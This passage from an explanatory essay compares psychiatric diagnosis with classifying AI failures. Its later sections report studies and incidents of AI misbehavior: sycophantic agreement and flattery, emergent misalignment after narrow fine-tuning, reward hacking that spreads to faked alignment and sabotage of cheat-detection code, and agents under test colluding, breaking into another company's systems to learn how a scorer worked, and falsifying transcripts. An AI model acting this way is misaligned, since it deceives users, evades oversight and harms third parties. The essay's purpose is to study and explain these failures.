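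The bank has to decide whether to release Model C. A doctor can watch Elena for a few years without treating her, and the closest the bank can come to that is to start with a few customers and have people check every reply that the probe flags. Whatever the bank does, calling Model C "deceptive" would invite the same argument as telling Elena that she has Alzheimer's disease. If a regulator required companies to report deceptive models, one company would report a model like this and another would not, because they understood the word differently. If companies instead had to report deceptive replies and probe results separately, the regulator would get both facts from both companies. It would still have to decide whether a probe result alone should stop a release.

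## Whether one psychiatric diagnosis has one cause

A record with separate fields for symptoms and mechanisms is useful even before anyone knows how the two correspond. Researchers need to know this, though, to decide which patients belong in the same study. Studying a thousand people with major depression together is a good way to find the underlying problem if they all share it, but if the label covers several problems, the results for different groups of patients will be mixed together. Supporters of mechanism-based classification think the label covers several, and cite heterogeneity and comorbidity as evidence.

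### Counting the ways to be depressed

Nine symptoms that can each be present or absent combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The number of combinations with five, six, seven, eight or nine symptoms is

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

The diagnosis also requires depressed mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 combinations, 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 include neither, because they draw five or more symptoms from the other seven. The remaining 256 − 29 = 227 combinations qualify.

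Anna and Ben, the imaginary patients whose only shared symptom was disturbed sleep, are an unusual pair. The 227 combinations form 25,651 pairs, and only 210 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, share just one symptom.

Since splitting the sub-symptoms raises the total into the thousands, the number of possible combinations says little about how much real patients differ.

### What real patients report

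In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Fried and Nesse counted the symptom combinations reported by 3,703 outpatients in STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression. The 12 separate symptoms in their data allowed 4,096 combinations, and patients reported 1,030 of them. Nearly half of those, 501, were each reported by only one patient. The most common combination was reported by only 1.8% of patients.

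The DSM has tried to sort depressed patients into more uniform groups with extra symptom criteria. A psychiatrist can describe a depression as "melancholic" if, for example, the patient takes no pleasure in anything, wakes too early and feels worst in the morning. Many researchers have thought this kind of depression has a stronger biological basis. Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, checked whether melancholic patients in the STAR*D data resembled each other more than other depressed patients did. The 1,053 melancholic patients had 646 different combinations of symptoms, or 0.61 per patient, compared with 0.62 for the others. The extra criteria had not produced a more uniform group.

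In *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024) measured how often each combination of symptoms occurred in the records of 155,474 people with symptoms of depression, PTSD, anxiety or schizophrenia. In all four groups, a few combinations were common and most were rare. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* reports that the 46,259 people in the depression group had 222 different combinations, and that 55.4% of these people had one of the ten most common. The reviewer calls Fried and Nesse's conclusion unwarranted, partly because Fried and Nesse treated questionnaire answers as the illness itself.

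The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Spiller's team used a nine-item questionnaire that counts insomnia and oversleeping as one item, so patients had fewer ways to differ. Most of their data came from American veterans, and 78% of the participants were men. Even so, almost half of the people with depression had a symptom combination outside the ten most common. A drug trial that enrolled only typical cases would miss many of the patients who might later take the drug.

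Spiller's team also simulated an imaginary disorder with five symptoms and found the same pattern of a few common combinations and many rare ones. The pattern appeared because the symptoms were correlated, whatever the reason for the correlation. So neither a common core of symptoms nor a long list of rare combinations is good evidence of whether a disorder has one cause or many.

Symptoms are a poor guide to the number of causes in other diseases too. Syphilis can cause either delusions of wealth or trouble walking, and flu and malaria both cause fever.

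### When one patient has several diagnoses

Ronald Kessler and colleagues interviewed a sample of Americans in the early 2000s for the National Comorbidity Survey Replication. Of those who had had a mental disorder in the previous year, 55% met the criteria for only one, 22% for two and 23% for three or more. If each diagnosis were a separate disease, it would be odd for almost half of them to have more than one.

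Some of this overlap comes from the criteria. Frank, another imaginary patient, is depressed, sleeps badly, is always tired and cannot concentrate. The last three symptoms are also enough to meet the symptom count for generalized anxiety disorder. If he has also worried excessively for six months, a clinician can give him a second diagnosis unless she decides that depression explains the worry better.

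Shared criteria cannot account for all comorbidity. One disorder can lead to another, as when someone with panic attacks starts drinking to calm down. Two disorders can also have the same cause, and researchers have looked for genetic evidence of this.

### Genetic overlap

A *genetic correlation* measures how much the genetic differences that raise the risk of one disorder also raise the risk of another. It is 1 if the genetic influences are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Twin studies have found a genetic correlation near 1 between anxiety and depression, according to *The next 10 years of behavioural genomic research*. Researchers were surprised to find that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder also share many genetic variants. Psychiatrists had long treated the two as separate illnesses, and the DSM at the time did not allow a patient to be diagnosed with both.

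In 2018, the Brainstorm Consortium, an international group of geneticists, published a much broader comparison, *Analysis of shared heritability in common disorders of the brain*. It covered 25 disorders, with 265,218 patients and 784,643 controls. Psychiatric disorders shared a good deal of their genetic risk with one another. Neurological disorders such as Parkinson's disease and epilepsy were more distinct, both from each other and from psychiatric disorders.

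The latest large analysis covers more than a million cases of 14 psychiatric disorders. Grotzinger, Werme, Peyrot and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, found that five underlying factors could account for most of the genetic overlap:

| Genetic factor | Disorders that mainly define it |
|---|---|
| Compulsive | Anorexia nervosa, obsessive-compulsive disorder |
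| Schizophrenia and bipolar | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism, ADHD |
| Internalizing | Major depression, PTSD, anxiety disorders |
| Substance use | Opioid, cannabis and alcohol use disorders, nicotine dependence |

On average, the factors explained about two-thirds of each disorder's measurable genetic variance. Tourette syndrome, the fourteenth disorder, fit poorly, with 87% of that variance unexplained. The researchers also added a single general factor for all mental illness, but it did not capture differences among the five narrower factors at 117 places in the genome. A general tendency toward mental illness was therefore not enough to explain the pattern.

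They also looked for places in the genome that distinguish patients with one disorder from patients with another. They found 412 such differences, and more than 99% were between disorders on different factors. That figure slightly overstates how well the factors divide the disorders, because the team left out comparisons among depression, PTSD and anxiety disorders. They did so because the genetic correlations among these disorders were all above 0.8, and the method can give false results for disorders that similar.

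These results count against treating depression and anxiety disorders as separate diseases with separate genetic causes. They don't show that the two have one mechanism, because diseases with different mechanisms can share genetic risk. For example, some variants in genes for nicotine receptors raise the risk of both lung cancer and emphysema, mainly because people who carry them tend to smoke more. Persuading people to stop smoking would help prevent both diseases, but a doctor would still have to treat them differently, since one is a tumor and the other destroys the air sacs in the lungs.

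People's choice of partners can also create a genetic correlation. If people with a family history of depression often have children with people with a family history of alcoholism, the children will tend to inherit variants for both, even if the variants are biologically unrelated. Grotzinger and colleagues think partner choice alone is unlikely to explain the high overlap within their factors.

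The better evidence that one label covers several conditions comes from comparing studies of the same disorder. The genetic correlation between different groups of patients with schizophrenia is about 0.95, but between groups with major depression it is only 0.76. Depression was also one of the diagnoses on which clinicians agreed least in the DSM-5 field trials. The genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia was 0.22 in people of European ancestry and 0.45 in people of East Asian ancestry, and earlier researchers had traced the difference to a single group of patients with severe, recurrent depression. Severe depression may therefore differ genetically from milder depression, although this evidence comes from only one unusual group.

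### Three biotypes of psychosis

Researchers can measure patients' biology and see which groups emerge, instead of starting from diagnoses and looking for shared biology. The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP) did this for psychosis, a loss of touch with reality that can include hallucinations or delusions. Its patients had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, or schizoaffective disorder, a diagnosis for people with both schizophrenia symptoms and major mood episodes.

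Brett Clementz and colleagues described the method in a 2022 replication study. They tested 711 patients' memory and thinking, eye movements, and ability to stop an action they had started, and recorded the brain's electrical responses to sounds. They combined the resulting 44 measurements per patient into nine scores, then grouped the patients using k-means clustering. In this procedure, a computer picks three starting points among the scores and assigns each patient to the nearest. It moves each point to the average of its group, reassigns the patients, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

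Patients in Biotype 1 did badly on the cognitive tests and had weak brain responses. Patients in Biotype 2 also did badly on the tests, but their brain responses were too strong and they had trouble stopping an action. Patients in Biotype 3 were close to normal on everything. All three diagnoses appeared in all three biotypes, though schizophrenia was more common in Biotype 1 and bipolar disorder in Biotype 3. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 717 new patients, they got almost identical groups. The subcommittee on biology for the next DSM includes the biotypes among its promising findings, according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026).

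The replication shows that the measurements are dependable. It is weaker evidence that psychosis comes in three natural kinds, because k-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests. A researcher who requested three groups from the heights of 700 adults would get a short, a medium and a tall group, even though height does not come in three kinds. Another 700 adults would yield nearly the same three groups. The groups would also differ in weight and shoe size, which the procedure had not used.

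Patients in Biotype 3 have had hallucinations or delusions, but their test results are nearly normal, so the tests have probably missed whatever made them ill. B-SNIP has shown that this set of biological measurements doesn't match the boundaries between diagnoses, but it has not found a cause for any of the biotypes. Whether the biotypes can help doctors choose drugs is a separate question.

### How HiTOP describes overlap

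HiTOP deals with overlap using symptoms alone. Psychologists ask large numbers of people about many symptoms and calculate how strongly each pair is correlated. They then use *factor analysis* to find fewer dimensions that could reproduce those correlations. Each symptom gets a *loading*, a number that shows how closely it follows a dimension. If two symptoms depend on a single dimension, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

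Repeating the process at higher levels produces a hierarchy. Symptoms form syndromes, and syndromes such as depression and generalized anxiety form a dimension called distress. Distress and fear form part of a broader spectrum called internalizing. Frank would have one high score for distress and more detailed scores for sleep and worry, so nobody would have to explain why he has two disorders at once.

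Researchers can also start from individual symptoms and ignore the DSM's groupings. Miriam Forbes and colleagues did this with the DSM's symptoms in *Reconstructing psychopathology* (2024), and the symptoms of major depression fell into several clusters, including distress, cognitive problems and disturbed sleep. That is a reason to doubt that depression is a single syndrome, but it doesn't show what causes any of the clusters.

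Fried (2026), in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, uses fish to illustrate the limits of grouping by resemblance. People classed fish together because they look alike and live in water, but a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to many other fish. Biologists needed a theory of descent to see that. Fried describes both the DSM and HiTOP as "proudly agnostic" about theory, and thinks a successful classification may need to explain why symptoms cluster.

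Correlations cannot supply that account. Suppose insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration each correlate with the other two at 0.5. A single hidden dimension on which each has a loading of 0.71 fits perfectly, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. But the same correlations would appear if there were no hidden dimension and each symptom made the other two worse. Factor analysis would give the same result in either case.

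### Symptoms that cause one another

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues developed this alternative into the *network theory* of mental disorders. Psychiatrists have often assumed that a hidden illness produces the symptoms of depression, just as a lung tumor causes coughing, chest pain and weight loss. Cough medicine may quiet the cough, but it won't remove the tumor. According to network theory, no hidden illness is needed, because the symptoms keep one another going.

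For example, a woman loses her job and lies awake worrying. The next day she is tired, can't concentrate, makes mistakes in an interview and blames herself, which keeps her awake again. The cycle may continue even after she finds a new job six months later. Her doctor could correctly diagnose depression under the DSM and find no single cause in her brain or her past that explains all her symptoms.

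Network theory also explains comorbidity without assuming a shared underlying cause. Depression and generalized anxiety share sleep problems, fatigue and poor concentration, and one disorder can lead to the other through these *bridge symptoms*. The different symptom combinations that Fried and Nesse counted would also fit the theory, since cycles could start at different symptoms and spread along different routes.

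Fried (2015) argues in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* that adding symptoms into a single score treats them as interchangeable signs of one disorder. But if insomnia causes fatigue, the two are different problems, and researchers who record only the total cannot find the link between them.

The main weakness of network theory is the evidence for it. Many studies survey a group once and draw a line between two symptoms if they remain correlated after controlling for all the others. Such a line doesn't show which symptom affects the other, or whether something the survey left out affects both. The diagrams rest on the same kind of data as HiTOP, though they can look like maps of causes.

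A disorder can also involve both a common cause and a network of symptoms. In a 2026 review, Fried treats symptoms as influencing one another but also allows for common causes such as trauma and poverty. He notes that treatment can also link two problems, as when antidepressants reduce a depressed patient's interest in sex. If he is right, psychiatrists should expect patients with the same diagnosis to differ and diagnoses to overlap, and a search for a single cause of depression would probably fail.

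### What would decide between them

The theories make different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes:

| Theory | Treatment relieves only the insomnia | Treatment removes an underlying cause |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden cause | The other symptoms remain | All the symptoms fade, in nearly every patient |
| Several hidden causes | The other symptoms remain | The symptoms fade only in patients with that cause |
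| Symptoms cause one another | The other symptoms ease too | The symptoms may persist, because they sustain one another |

Daniel Freeman and colleagues ran a trial in 2017 that comes close to testing the insomnia column. They randomly assigned 3,755 British university students with insomnia to either an online course of sleep therapy or their usual care. After ten weeks, the students who took the course slept much better (by about 1.1 standard deviations) and reported slightly less paranoia and fewer hallucinations (by about 0.2 each). Sleep seems to affect the other symptoms, as network theory predicts, but the effect was small, so the paranoia and hallucinations probably had mostly other causes. Many students also dropped out, and the trial did not study patients with a diagnosed psychosis.

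No equally clear result supports a single hidden cause for depression. To establish one, researchers would need to find a process that is present in nearly all depressed patients and begins before their symptoms, and show that stopping it relieves all of those symptoms. If the process turned up in only a third of patients, and stopping it helped only that third, the evidence would favor several causes. The genetic differences between groups of depressed patients make several causes more likely than one, but they can't show how many there are.

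If network theory is right about some patients, their symptoms are part of the process that makes them ill, so classifying by symptom becomes hard to distinguish from classifying by mechanism. A psychiatrist would learn little by looking for a hidden cause in those patients. She would need to know which symptom came first and what followed it, and a DSM checklist does not record that.

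## Whether one kind of AI misbehavior has one cause

Psychiatrists can rarely remove a suspected cause of depression to see which patients recover, but the same experiment is fairly easy with a language model. Researchers can copy a model, change the copy by retraining it or altering one pattern in its activations, and ask both versions the same question.

The cause of an AI failure can mean either the process in the network that produces a reply or whatever in training created that process. Two failures may have separate causes in the network but share a cause in training, much as lung cancer and emphysema are different diseases that smoking can cause.

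### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pre-training. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about her, so it has to have read the date. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. Statisticians use the share of things seen once to estimate how often something new will turn up, so about one question in five is likely to concern a birthday the model never read. They conclude that a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

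Their general result compares writing statements with judging them. In the judging task, half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. For any model fresh from pre-training,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V*/*E* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, about 1/364 for a birthday, and δ is small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model that misjudges 15% of such statements should therefore get nearly 30% wrong when it writes them.

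Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues think the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points. Their argument about tests rests on this arithmetic and their survey of scoring rules. They did not train a model under both rules to see whether it stopped guessing.

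"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also describes errors that have little to do with guessing. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP", so it does not handle the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word and counts correctly. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text. Giving credit for "I don't know" might reduce how often models make up people's birthdays, but it would do little about mistakes that appear often in the training text.

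### A familiar name and an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced one kind of invented answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a stand-in for part of the network out of 30 million features and used it to diagram which features drove a given answer. Then they checked the diagram by changing those features in the real model.

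Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". Asked in an ordinary chat what sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features that push the model toward declining to answer. Features that respond to any conversation with a user activate this group, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates the group further. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the group, and the model answers "basketball".

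To test this account, the researchers strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail without interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, although the model evidently could not recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their coauthors.

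The diagram is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. An earlier team had found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and could use them to make it invent facts about unknown subjects. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that team tested only English. The post also describes a model that confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. That looks like a different fault, since the tower is familiar and the stored fact is wrong.

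Kalai's team explains why a model that has only been pre-trained guesses. The Anthropic team shows how post-training taught one model to decline to answer when it doesn't know, and how a name it only partly recognized could make it guess anyway. Model A, the grapefruit chatbot that had seen almost nothing about the drug in training, could have failed this way if it recognized the drug's name but didn't know about the interaction.

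### False answers when the right one is available

Model B, by contrast, gives the right answer when someone asks neutrally. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied this using simple questions in which the user first offers an answer, for example that 18 − 12 is 5. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so if it then agreed with the 5, ignorance could not be the reason.

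They compared this *sycophantic agreement* with *genuine agreement*, in which the user's answer is right and the model repeats it. Someone who saw only that the model had agreed could not tell the two apart. To look for a difference in the activations, the researchers averaged the vector *h* over replies with a given behavior and subtracted the average over replies without it:

*w* = mean of *h* (behavior present) − mean of *h* (behavior absent)

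The product *h* · *w* then scores how far any reply lies in that direction. They judged the score by its AUROC, the chance that a random reply with the behavior scores higher than a random reply without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, the AUROC for telling agreement with a correct user apart from agreement with a mistaken one was between about 0.6 and 0.8 in the early layers and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The network therefore computes something that depends on whether the user is right, even when its reply agrees with the user in both cases.

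This does not show that the model lies, and Vennemeyer's team treats the connection to deception as an open question. On these easy questions, the model almost never agreed with a wrong answer unless the researchers steered it. On a harder set, which included questions such as what lies under Denver's airport, 49.8% of its replies agreed with the user's misinformation. But the researchers had not checked which of the harder questions the model could answer correctly by itself, so some of the errors may have come from ignorance.

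### Whether sycophancy is one thing

"Sycophancy" also covers flattery, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added a third behavior, exaggerated praise such as "You are fantastic", and asked whether it shares a direction with sycophantic agreement.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a similarity of about 0.99, so the network seemed to represent both kinds of agreement in the same way. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in all layers.

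Subtracting one average from another always produces a direction, just as k-means always produces clusters, such as the biotypes of psychosis, so the direction alone is weak evidence that the behaviors share a mechanism. Steering is a better test, because if the behaviors had one mechanism, strengthening one should strengthen the others.

| Model | Behavior the researchers steered | Average change in that behavior (percentage points) | Average of the largest change in another behavior |
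|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The changes were mostly confined to the targeted behavior. The separation was less sharp in longer conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions similarly increased how often it reversed its position (by 0.14 and 0.10 reversals). The evidence on praise is also more artificial, because the researchers inserted the compliments themselves and did not test flattery in natural conversations.

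Agreeing with someone's factual mistake may also differ from adopting their opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, borrowed the *double dissociation* test from neuropsychology. If one patient can understand speech but not produce it, and another can produce it but not understand it, the two abilities probably depend on different processes.

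Their dataset contained conversations in which a model first corrects a false claim or declines to take sides, and the user then pushes back. They trained probes to detect when the model gives in, using one kind of conversation, and tried them on the other:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC in Gemma-3-12B | AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
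| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy detected the other nearly as well, but in Llama it lost much of its accuracy. The directions for the two kinds had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering showed the same contrast, with the other kind's direction having a much smaller effect in Llama. Baez and colleagues warn that steering worked less well on factual sycophancy in Llama, possibly because their examples differed in some irrelevant way.

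If the result holds, whether "giving in to the user" is one failure or two depends on the model. Psychiatrists would face a similar problem if depression were one disease in some patients and a combination of two in others.

These experiments distinguish processes inside the network but do not show that the processes have separate origins. Raters may like both compliments and agreement, so a single training reward could strengthen both. A developer choosing which activations to suppress should treat praise and agreement as two problems, but one deciding what to reward might be able to treat them as a single problem.

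### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of one cause with many effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

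Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehavior largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear after training on secure code either. The insecure and classroom versions used the same code, so the cause must be something that the framing changes.

Marks and colleagues suggest that training changes how the model represents the character it is playing. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act as a malicious assistant in every context. Insecure code written for a class doesn't suggest malice, because the writer is only doing what the teacher asked. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for why models trained to use archaic bird names also began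 saying that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might have done.

OpenAI researchers looked for such a character in the activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that training data other than insecure code could cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car repair, and it became broadly misaligned each time. A model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery. Models that had never had safety training also became misaligned.

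The researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined.

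Two follow-ups in 2026 found something similar in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four such models. By steering single features in well-behaved models, they produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

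The other follow-up, on Qwen2.5-14B, tested two explanations of why narrow training causes broad misalignment. The model may treat the bad examples as evidence about who is writing, as Marks and colleagues propose. Or the broad misalignment may be a by-product of parameter changes that serve the narrow task but happen to affect other behavior too. The researchers identified a small set of persona directions that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the parameter updates only cut it to 26.6%. If broad misalignment were only a by-product of the parameter changes, this last intervention should have worked better. But this is one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason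 for the spread as an open question.

A single cause also doesn't fully explain what these models do. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. None of these profiles matched the effect of any single feature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied from question to question. The model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would go wrong, so some of the cause predated that training.

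Restoring a model's honesty can also leave some of its other misbehavior in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model toward honesty raised that score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, higher than before the training, but more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned.

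*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the same replies get quite different misalignment rates under different judges or cut-offs, and that a single rate can make general incompetence look like malice. Its benchmark therefore scores eight misbehaviors separately and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one.

### From cheating to sabotage

Training on deliberately bad code is artificial, but reward hacking, or cheating for a high score, can arise in ordinary training. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They trained a model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat, then on coding tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible.

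Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to agree with its training, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the other misconduct, although the cheating continued. This matches the security-course result and again suggests that whether one bad act leads to others depends on what the act implies about the character.

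OpenAI's result was milder. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though they became more deceptive, hallucinated more and sabotaged oversight more often. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of misalignment. OpenAI's main test used 44 chat questions and counted only malicious intent and support for illegal or unethical acts, so it did not cover sabotage during a coding job. Differences in the models and their training could also matter.

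The rise in hallucination suggests that a model might also make false statements partly because it learned to cheat on programming tasks. An incident log that classified these errors only as "hallucination" would not show the connection.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *M-CARE* lists the names that people gave the episode, including sycophancy, alignment failure, reward hacking and over-optimization. Sycophancy describes the behavior, while reward hacking and over-optimization are proposed causes.

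In a post in early May, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the problem worse. Its automated tests and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

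OpenAI's explanation, which the company called an early assessment, fits the idea that one reward can strengthen both praise and agreement. But it is an informed guess about a mixture of causes, because OpenAI published no comparison in which it retrained the model with each change removed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

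Classified by behavior, the attack on Hugging Face would be an "unauthorized intrusion", the same label a thief stealing customer data would get. METR inferred a different motive from a thief's. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by accident, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. By motive, the intrusion belongs with the deleted test that Lindsey described in Claude's programming tasks, even though the intrusion harmed another company and not just a file.

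The motive matters for prevention. If the agents had been trying to get the answers, guarding the answers would have been a sensible response. But agents trying to fool a scorer have a reason to attack anything that might reveal how the scorer works, and a test with impossible tasks gives them more reason.

METR inferred the motive from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Its investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score.

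Even a correct account of the motive does not explain why the agents were willing to act on it even though their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR's remit did not cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior.

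The incident form with separate fields for behavior and mechanism would record the two cases like this:

| Field | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | Broke into another company's systems |
| Evidence for the behavior | Strong: many users saw it and OpenAI confirmed it | Strong: messages and transcripts |
| Suspected mechanism | Training that rewarded user approval, combined with other changes | An attempt to learn how to fool the test's scorer; origin in training unknown |
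| Evidence for the mechanism | Moderate: the developer's own account, without a test of each change | Moderate for the motive, none for its origin in training |

### Which labels split, which merge, and in which models

| Behavioral label | Result so far | Models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Splits into invented answers, miscounting, repeated errors and others | Claude 3.5 Haiku for the known-entity circuit, DeepSeek-V3 for miscounting | Detailed tracing for only a few prompts |
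| Sycophancy: agreement and praise | Splits | Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Artificial examples of praise |
| Sycophancy: facts and opinions | Splits in one model, mostly merges in the other | Llama-3.1-8B (splits), Gemma-3-12B (merges) | Only two models |
| Insecure code, bad advice and malice | Largely merge | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and other open models | Rates depend on the judge |
| Cheating, deception and sabotage | Merge, to different degrees | Models at Anthropic and OpenAI | The two companies measured misalignment differently |

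Most of these models are small or more than a year old, and researchers chose several of them because they were easy to study. To show that praise and agreement separate in general, a team would have to fix its method in advance and apply it to models from many developers, including the largest. Even ten successes in a row would be weak evidence, since by the calculation used for Model C's clean test results, up to about a quarter of all models could still lack the separation. Models are also less independent than patients, since many are trained on much the same web text.

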